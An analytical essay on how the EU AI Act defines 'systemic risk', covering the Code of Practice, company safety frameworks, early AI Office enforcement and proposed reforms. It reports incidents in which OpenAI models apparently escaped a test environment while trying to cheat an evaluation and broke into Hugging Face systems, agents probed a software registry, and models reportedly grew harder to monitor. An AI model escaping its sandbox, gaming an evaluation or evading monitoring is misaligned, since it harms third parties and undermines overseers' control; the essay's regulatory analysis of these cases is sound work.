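Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

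Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes a statement in which xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused the whole Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went beyond the Act.

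Meta would still face that uncertainty even after refusing to sign the Code, because it would have to apply Article 3(65) to any model with systemic risk, and do so without the Code's list of specified risks.

Signing the Code of Practice is only weak evidence of how a company understands systemic risk. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to a small number of providers, so many of the 21 signatories may never have to use it. Those that do can discuss how to apply it in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. They could develop a common reading of "systemic risk" there, but it would not bind the courts.

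### A model framework

Signatories of the safety chapter must write a framework that explains how they assess and reduce systemic risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted one for an imaginary company, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code, although METR warns that it may not fully comply. The draft is useful for comparison because it shows what a company would have to decide for itself.

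METR counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm" to any of the interests listed in Article 3(65), but its definition leaves out the Union market. When the imaginary company looks for risks beyond the four specified ones, it asks whether they stem from advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact on society at scale. The slanted chat assistant could therefore count as a systemic risk without any argument about what "market" means. A real company that used this wording would apply a simpler test than the Act's.

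METR defines its example tiers by what a model can do. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It reaches the weapons tier if it can give expert-level help that significantly improves a non-expert's chance of making or using a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people.

That tier excludes radiological weapons, because METR expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons, because attackers would find it very hard to obtain the material. The first exclusion depends on severity and the second largely on probability, so both parts of Article 3(2) influence the tier, even though it contains no figure for the probability of an attack. A signatory could not simply copy these exclusions, because the Code also specifies radiological and nuclear risks.

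METR lists possible safeguards for harmful manipulation but leaves the tier's definition blank. The cyberattack scenarios likewise put the damage at "$X billion". A company has to fill in these blanks, and the Act provides no figures for them.

In the draft, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words. It also forecasts when its models will reach the next tier, giving an early, a middle and a late date. This forecast estimates when a capability will arrive, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of risk, even though a capable model may never harm anyone.

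The third role is in judging the overall risk. METR cites a framework that suggests a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Assuming independent chances, a company that stayed exactly at this limit for ten years would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of contributing to such damage. If five companies each used the limit for their own models, the chance that at least one model would contribute in a given year would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, so a limit that looks tolerable for one provider may be too high for the EU as a whole.

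### What three companies published

Three frameworks published in 2025 differ noticeably from METR's example: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September). Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison applies only to these versions.

| Framework | Main risks covered | What the thresholds measure | When the risk is acceptable |
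|---|---|---|---|
| METR's example | The four specified risks, plus others the company selects | Mainly capabilities | After the company weighs tiers, estimates of probability and severity, safeguards and a safety margin |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | When safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
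| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist human control | "Critical capability levels" | When a written safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Rates of bad behaviour in tests | When the model stays below those rates |

None of the three companies set a threshold for discrimination, privacy or another fundamental right. Self-improving AI and automated AI research fall under loss of control, one of the four specified risks, because the Code treats automated research as a possible cause of it. OpenAI's framework left persuasion to other policies instead of tracking it, so a provider using that framework would have to assess harmful manipulation separately to follow the Code.

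The published thresholds closely follow the list of specified risks, as critics of that list expected. The companies may still have considered other risks, such as discrimination, in a report to the AI Office, or dealt with them in their rules on how models should behave.

The three frameworks also set no maximum probability of harm. xAI's comes closest, but its limits apply to failure rates in tests. It aimed for its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty.

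OpenAI's framework did specify a severity of harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A company that applies OpenAI's standard could leave out an attack that kills 200 people, which California might treat as catastrophic. Article 3(65) does not indicate which standard is closer to "significant".

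### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office relied on voluntary cooperation at first. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler also found that the AI Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk.

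Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

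It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

These accounts suggest that the AI Office was mainly interested in security, control and misuse. They include no questions about the probability of a catastrophe, the size of a model's effect on the Union market, or discrimination. But the AI Office may have asked about these in the requests or in earlier discussions, so we can't conclude that it considers only the four specified risks systemic.

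Virkkunen gave more detail in October, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in several incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. Constantin also relays a report from Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

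The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

To estimate a probability from the number of incidents, the AI Office would also need to know how many tests the companies ran. Four escapes would be a rate of 0.4% in 1,000 comparable tests, but 0.0004% in a million. The question about effects in the EU could help show an impact on the Union market. But it could also concern the Commission's jurisdiction or the "Union level" risks in Article 55, so it does not show how the Commission reads Article 3(65).

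The unit responsible for this work is small, with 36 people as of July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but 36 people could hardly repeat every provider's assessment for every new model. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations.

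Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on whether any particular risk is systemic.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

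In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

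The EU learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which disclosed it publicly and notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

Their doubt is understandable given the definition of a serious incident. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49), the incident must lead "directly or indirectly" to one of these outcomes:

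- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

No one is known to have died or been injured. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the disruption does not seem to have been irreversible. The intrusion may have breached fundamental-rights rules if the models gained access to personal data. It also arguably caused serious harm to property, depending on whether "property" includes data and computer systems and on how much the intrusion cost. The Code is clearer for signatories such as OpenAI, because it gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

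The intrusion is fairly strong evidence of a systemic risk, though a single event can only be evidence, because a risk is a possibility. Escaping from a test environment and entering another company's systems takes hacking skills that weaker models largely lack, so the danger is plausibly specific to high-impact capabilities. Many firms get models and data from Hugging Face, so a more damaging intrusion could affect products across the value chain and, through them, the market.

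The actual damage may still have been too small for a "significant impact on the Union market". An assessment would then have to rely on what could reasonably have happened, such as a model secretly altering files that thousands of firms download. As a signatory, OpenAI need not settle this, because loss of control is a specified risk. Cyber offence fits less well because no human attacker used the models.

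The intrusion is therefore best understood as evidence of a systemic risk, and probably also as a serious incident. But an event can easily be the first without being the second. If a model escaped, reached a hospital's network and stopped before doing any damage, the escape would be a clear warning of a systemic risk, but it might not be a serious incident, because none of the listed outcomes occurred. The AI Office could miss some of the most useful evidence if companies reported only what Article 3(49) requires.

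OpenAI's other disclosures suggest that this could happen. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw in it. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the registry, but described the tasks as harmless and could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not filed an incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

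Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not made its legal reasoning public and may have judged that no serious harm had occurred. Fear of admitting fault is a poor reason not to report because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

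A more basic objection is that the Act may not apply to such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exclusion covers the incidents. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and would hardly include an accidental escape.

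The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development. If the exclusion removed everything before release, "development" would apply only to further development of models already on the market, or to risks that remain after release. The reply is stronger if a model involved in the intrusion was already on the EU market. However, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU. At the same time, its spokesperson insisted that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases.

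### Grok's sexualised images on X

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's model Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent, and many of these images spread on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises when a company builds an AI model into a large platform. The model makes the images quickly and cheaply, and the platform supplies the photographs and the audience.

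The Digital Services Act (DSA) fits this case well. X is large enough to have the DSA's extra duties for very large platforms, and the images involve illegal content, fundamental rights and gender-based violence, all of which the DSA covers in its list of systemic risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

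The AI Act's definition fits this case less well. Grok's many images clearly violated people's dignity and privacy, but weaker image generators can also undress people in photographs, so the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Grok differed mostly in its reach, because it was built into X. Under the narrow reading, a provider could also deny that the images had a significant impact on the Union market, though under the broad reading large-scale violations of fundamental rights would be enough.

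xAI had signed the safety chapter, and the examples in its Appendix 1.1 include non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It therefore had to consider such images as a possible systemic risk. Whether it did so, and what it concluded, is not public. Nor does the Commission's use of the DSA show that it thought the AI Act's definition did not cover the images, because in January it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

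Under recital 118 of the AI Act, authorities would presume that X's risk management under the DSA also fulfils the AI Act's duties for the sexualised images on X. This presumption would not cover the risk that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons.

This presumption has three weaknesses here. First, people can also use Grok through its own website and app, where the model is not part of a very large platform. Second, the presumption makes sense only if X carried out a proper assessment, since otherwise a breach of one law would excuse a breach of the other. Third, a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack, so the AI Office could still require a separate assessment under Article 55.

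Lawmakers have since used the 2026 omnibus to ban AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Authorities can enforce it without showing that the model is among the most advanced or that the images affected the Union market.

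## Is the open wording a fault, and how could it be improved?

In 2026, lawmakers banned one specific harm, AI-generated intimate images. This approach works once a harm is familiar, but Article 3(65) also has to cover harms that nobody has listed yet. Legal scholars disagree about whether this justifies such open wording.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey accepts that general-purpose models need regulation, but argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by attaching legal duties to it. Courts and regulators then have to find experts to tell them what "systemic risk" covers, and those experts may be wrong. In Carey's example from EU fisheries law, rules on the mesh size of fishing nets were meant to let small fish escape, because scientists thought this would protect the stocks. Experts later questioned the policy because removing the largest fish weakened the genetic stock.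 But the fisheries rule set a size that inspectors could check and lawmakers could correct. Article 3(65) contains nothing that definite, which makes it hard to tell when it needs correcting.

Carey also points out that the Act's tests are backward-looking, because they compare each new model with earlier ones. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea of "empty" legal formulas, which leave every decision open while giving the impression of action. This criticism is too harsh on the compute threshold, since a provider can tell fairly clearly from it whether it must notify the Commission. But it is a fair criticism of the risk assessment, because a provider cannot tell from a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP which dangers to look for.

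His third objection is about the line between models and systems. Suppose a small firm builds a companionship app on a model with systemic risk. The model's provider has duties under Article 55, but if the app is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the firm has little more than transparency duties. Yet the firm chooses the users, instructions and tools, and any harm will happen in its app. Carey concedes that extending the duties to such firms could overburden small companies and scatter responsibility for managing the risk. Because the gap comes from the Act's structure, a more precise definition of systemic risk would not close it.

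Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a convergence problem under the DSA, in which experts from different fields reach different but legitimate assessments. The same problem arises here. A computer scientist studying the slanted chat assistant with 50 million users might find that 3% of its answers favour one party. A political scientist might run an experiment and detect no change in how people intend to vote. A lawyer might conclude that the slant still interferes with citizens' freedom to form their own opinions. The harms also develop at different speeds. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* contrasts risks to one person's health, which can appear fairly quickly, with risks to democracy, which may take decades to develop and affect millions of people.

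A more precise definition could specify one of these methods, such as counting only measurable changes in votes. But picking one would mean deciding what matters in a democracy, and critics disagree about who should decide that.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Carey thinks the Act leaves that decision largely to the companies that create the risk. They have most of the technical expertise, so he expects them to concentrate on dangers they can measure and model. Palumbo (2026) turns this worry into a constitutional argument in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*.

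The EU's treaties reserve political choices to its legislature, which normally means the Parliament and the Council. The principle goes back to *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which the Court of Justice limited the powers a European authority could hand over to private bodies. As Palumbo reads the case law, a choice is political if it means balancing conflicting interests without objective criteria that a court could use to review the result. Deciding how much distortion of public debate a society should tolerate seems to be such a choice. In a later case on the surveillance of sea borders, the Court held that the legislature itself had to decide on powers that seriously interfere with fundamental rights, such as the power to apprehend people.

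Palumbo concludes that the systemic-risk rules in both the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act delegate political discretion in a way that EU constitutional law does not allow. The Commission's supervision does not solve the problem, because the Commission is not the legislature either.

The argument is stronger against the DSA. A platform that removes lawful posts to reduce a systemic risk restricts other people's speech on its own judgment, whereas a model provider mostly changes its own product. Palumbo replies that some models work somewhat like search engines, so their filters can also affect access to information. For example, if a provider makes its model refuse most questions about virology, students lose a source of lawful information. But Palumbo acknowledges that the Court has never applied these limits to risk-based regulation. *Meroni* was about official powers, and a court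 might well treat a duty to assess one's own product differently.

Even if the legal argument fails, the criticism has some merit. In the earlier example of cyber offence, the company had to explain why €6 million a year in expected harm was acceptable. No elected body had set a limit, and the company had an obvious interest in finding the harm acceptable.

### Legal certainty and fines

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, under which people must be able to find out what a rule requires of them. It matters more when a company can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. But EU courts have required less precision than companies would like.

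The closest precedent is a 2025 judgment on the DSA. The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform, partly because the law did not explain exactly how to count active users. Zalando had 83 million in total, but attributed only about 31 million to the part of its shop where other sellers offer goods, well below the 45 million threshold. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that rules must be clear and precise but need not remove all doubt about how to interpret them. The EU's General Court held that a provider has to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate the number. It also rejected the argument that the rule was uncertain because the Commission had not adopted the more detailed act provided for in the DSA.

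According to Courthouse News, Zalando denied posing a "systemic risk", called for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions" and said it would appeal. The General Court also rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation, but scholars still dispute what that judgment decided about systemic risk (Stanescu, 2026, *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*).

These rulings make it unlikely that a court would strike down Article 3(65) for vagueness, but they are less useful as a guide to what the article requires. A shop that is unsure how to count its users can be safe by counting everyone who visits. A model provider has no such safe option, because there is always another possible harm it could add to its assessment.

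Competition law is a closer comparison on penalties, because it has long combined broad prohibitions with large fines. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), a consultancy that had helped organise cartels argued that it could not have foreseen a fine, since it did not sell the products concerned. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and that courts may clarify a prohibition case by case as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable.

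Even a provider with good lawyers might reasonably be told that "Union market" has two defensible meanings. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it would be hard to call a company negligent if it chose one of those meanings in good faith and documented its reasons. The vagueness may therefore weaken enforcement more than it puts careful companies at legal risk. For the first few years, the AI Office would have a stronger case for fining companies that skipped an assessment than those that reached the wrong conclusion in one.

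### The case for an open standard

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty not to drive dangerously. A rule settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard leaves that to whoever judges the case. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule makes most sense when the same situation comes up often. Few companies develop models with systemic risk, and the models keep changing, so writing a detailed rule for every danger they might pose would be wasteful.

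A precise definition may also be impossible, because no one can list all the dangers in advance. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that very detailed rules cannot cover every contingency, and that open-ended standards "may, on balance, be preferable to more prescriptive approaches". They compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to stay too hard for AI for at least several years.

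Kolt and colleagues offer only a qualified defence of the open wording. They discuss how laws should adapt to new information, but they criticise Article 3(65) itself for treating systemic risk as little more than large-scale harm. They also think the words "reasonably foreseeable" fit badly with failures that cascade unpredictably. The foreseeability requirement limits the main argument for the open wording. The article can cover a harm that lawmakers did not foresee in 2024, as long as a careful provider could foresee it later. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the article covers it only once its effects are "actual", or if the model's reach is enough.

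Precise rules are also easier for companies to design around. If the law listed 100 dangerous pathogens and required models to refuse help with each, a company could comply fully even if its model produced instructions for modifying a pathogen that wasn't listed. An open standard makes this harder because the AI Office can assess whether the danger is serious instead of checking a list.

EU case law gives these arguments some support. Palumbo criticises the systemic-risk rules but notes that the Court of Justice has accepted open wording in media and platform law, where circumstances change quickly. EU courts also accept precautionary measures. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court now called the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that its use made human infections harder to treat. The authorities did not have to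 wait for full proof, but they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The judgment supports regulating AI before anyone can calculate the probability of a disaster, but it does not justify leaving companies to guess what "Union market" means, since a cautious law can still be clear.

Finally, defenders argue that officials can revise guidance faster than lawmakers can amend a regulation. Drafting of the Code began in October 2024, according to Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025), and ended in July 2025, after missing a May deadline. That took about nine months, while the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But the 2026 omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, took only about eight months. Lawmakers can evidently move quickly when they want to, so the speed of guidance is a weaker reason to leave the definition alone.

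### What the Code of Practice solves

The Code largely resolves the complaint about legal certainty for the four specified risks. A signatory has to assess cyber offence and harmful manipulation, for example, without first proving that they affect the market or are specific to advanced models. These risks also come up with every new model, so Kaplow would favour a rule for them. For any other risk, such as discrimination or false medical advice, a signatory still has to apply the disputed wording of Article 3(65).

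The Code does less to resolve the complaint about delegation. Carey, writing about the drafts, observed that the Act had in effect passed the definition to more than a thousand participants in the drafting, including the companies that would have to follow it. He feared that they would narrow systemic risk to what they could measure, and took the treatment of fundamental rights as an early sign. The final text requires signatories to consider those rights, but the companies still set their own risk tiers and decide, subject to the AI Office's review, which risks are acceptable. Palumbo's objection still applies, because neither the experts who wrote the Code nor the officials who assessed it are the EU's legislature.

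On the convergence problem, the Code calls for companies to draw on several kinds of evidence but doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict. The AI Office therefore has to choose between the computer scientist's, the political scientist's and the lawyer's assessments when it reviews the company's report. This is some improvement, because a single public body can at least treat similar cases alike.

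The Code also cannot close the gap between models and systems. It makes the model's provider consider how others may use the model, including which tools they connect to it, but it cannot bind the firm that runs the companionship app.

### The repair that Hacker and colleagues propose

Hacker and colleagues think that the EU should amend the definition, because no code of practice can fix it. They propose four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic, based on themes they found in other fields' definitions: scale, collective harm (such as people losing trust in court evidence), possible irreversibility and complexity.

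They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. At the first, many products depend on one model, so its biased answers appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the second, several similar models fail together. The third concerns models built into large platforms, like Grok on X, and the fourth concerns models built into public or financial institutions. Their example of the fourth is predictive policing, where a system trained on biased records sends more patrols to the same neighbourhoods and entrenches the bias.

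The four levels are useful mainly because they show how much the Act leaves out. Article 55 works well for the first level, where one provider can examine one model. At the second level, a provider would need information about its rivals' models, and at the fourth, it would need to know how a police force uses the results. Better wording in Article 3(65) would not give the provider that information.

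Their most practical proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule for which models have the extra duties, which the Act combines. The definition would no longer mention the most advanced models. A different provision would limit the duties by training compute, test results, release date or company size. The definition would then not shift as the most advanced models improve, and it would not imply that weaker models are harmless.

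The DSA already keeps the two questions apart. Doing the same in the AI Act would create more work for providers and for a small AI Office. If a risk no longer had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, providers with duties under Article 55 would have to assess every large-scale harm that their models share with weaker ones. However, the change would also end many of the arguments about older models.

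Hacker and colleagues suggest that guidelines or a new recital could first state that an impact on the Union market includes effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers could later delete the reference to the market from the definition. The Commission could issue guidelines without an amendment to the Act, but the Court of Justice could still reject the Commission's interpretation.

### Discrimination, hallucinations and the environment

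Hacker and colleagues test their criteria on three disputed harms and compare the results with the two existing laws.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act as it stands | The four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Systemic | Systemic, though the evidence on advanced models is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucinations | Systemic only where a very large platform or search engine uses AI | Doubtful | Generally systemic |
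| Climate and environmental damage | Arguably systemic, through its effects on health and rights | Systemic | Systemic |

Discrimination is hard to classify as a systemic risk under the AI Act because it is unclear whether the most advanced models make it worse. Some studies find that larger models with suitable training show less explicit bias, while others find that implicit bias grows with size, for example in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced models are still more dangerous overall because people use them more widely and trust them more. They add that biased hiring and lending distort the economy, which helps to show an impact on the market. Their argument is plausible, but it bases the risk on reach and trust, whereas Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to capabilities.

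Hallucinations are false or misleading statements that a model produces, often with confidence. They fit the Act badly because better models generally make fewer of them. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4, though both models are now old. The risk could still be higher in advanced models if their mistakes are more convincing, as in the earlier example of false medical advice. Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as systemic. Under their criteria, hallucinations would count as systemic once false statements damage public information at scale. A single case would not be enough, even one as serious as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children.

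They find environmental damage easier to fit into the Act, because the largest models use the most energy and water. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use even more. Climate damage also has well-documented economic effects, and carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

But such damage is much harder to attribute to one model. Suppose a model uses one terawatt-hour of electricity a year. The EU uses roughly 2,500, so the model's share is 0.04%. Every provider could truthfully report that its contribution was negligible, even if the total was large. Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to the environmental effects of AI as a whole, while Article 55 requires an assessment from each provider.

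### Are the four criteria easier to apply?

They are easier in one important respect, because with the slanted assistant the provider would no longer have to define the market or prove that older models were less biased. It could assess the damage directly. Fifty million users is a large scale, and an election is a collective decision, so distorting one also harms people who were not misled. It is less clear that the damage is irreversible, since voters can choose another government a few years later.

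In their proposal, Hacker and colleagues do not specify whether a risk has to meet all four criteria or only some. A three-day power cut across several countries is large, collective and likely to cascade, but it might not count as systemic if irreversibility is essential, because it is mostly reversible apart from any deaths. If any one criterion is enough, a single accidental death might qualify because it is irreversible.

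The criteria also have no thresholds. Discrimination meets the scale criterion when it affects "substantial portions" of protected groups, which is about as vague as "significant impact". All three test cases count as systemic, or generally do, and the only examples that fail are isolated incidents. The tests therefore show that the criteria are broad enough to include harms that the Act may miss, but not how they would classify borderline cases.

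The criteria also do not settle the role of probability. The paper's introduction refers to the scale of "expected damage", which could mean damage weighted by its probability, but Hacker and colleagues do not develop the idea. A provider using their criteria would still not know how to compare a small, unknown chance of an epidemic with a near-certain but milder harm.

The proposal describes systemic risk better than Article 3(65) does, and separating the risks from the models covered would remove real confusion. However, the proposal would not make the remaining judgements much more precise.

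### Other proposals

Khutsishvili's complaint is almost the opposite of Carey's. Khutsishvili argues that the Act is too definite, treating "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" as settled categories while researchers are still arguing about them. In this view, the Act also rests on the undemonstrated assumption that more capable models bring more systemic risk, and so gives too little attention to the institutions that use them. Khutsishvili would treat the categories as provisional and have multidisciplinary bodies monitor and revise them. This proposal is based on "anticipatory governance", which combines forecasting, experiments and regular revision. Finland has tried this approach in areas such as budgeting and the design of regulation.

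Khutsishvili and Carey can both be right, because the Act is rigid about who has duties but vague about which risks those duties concern. It assigns the duties through a fixed category tied to advanced models. Provisional categories would help with the rigidity, but they could make the vagueness worse for companies, which would have to follow a definition that was both unclear and likely to change.

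Kolt and colleagues put less weight on definitions. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, institutions that adapt as evidence arrives, and risk thresholds that allow for sudden, cascading failures. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how far the disease has spread. Acting this early on AI would sometimes restrict a model that turned out to be harmless, and how many such mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm acting too late might do. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* would supplement the Act's approach to risk by also considering how far AI disrupts society. This might suit slow changes in trust or social norms, but disruption can be good as well as bad, so someone would still have to decide which changes to prevent.

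A much smaller change would be to add wording like that in Article 34 of the DSA, which requires platforms to consider both the severity and the probability of systemic risks. Similar wording in Article 55 of the AI Act would make clear that every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code, has to consider how likely a harm is as well as how large. It would not give companies a number, and they would still disagree about epidemics.
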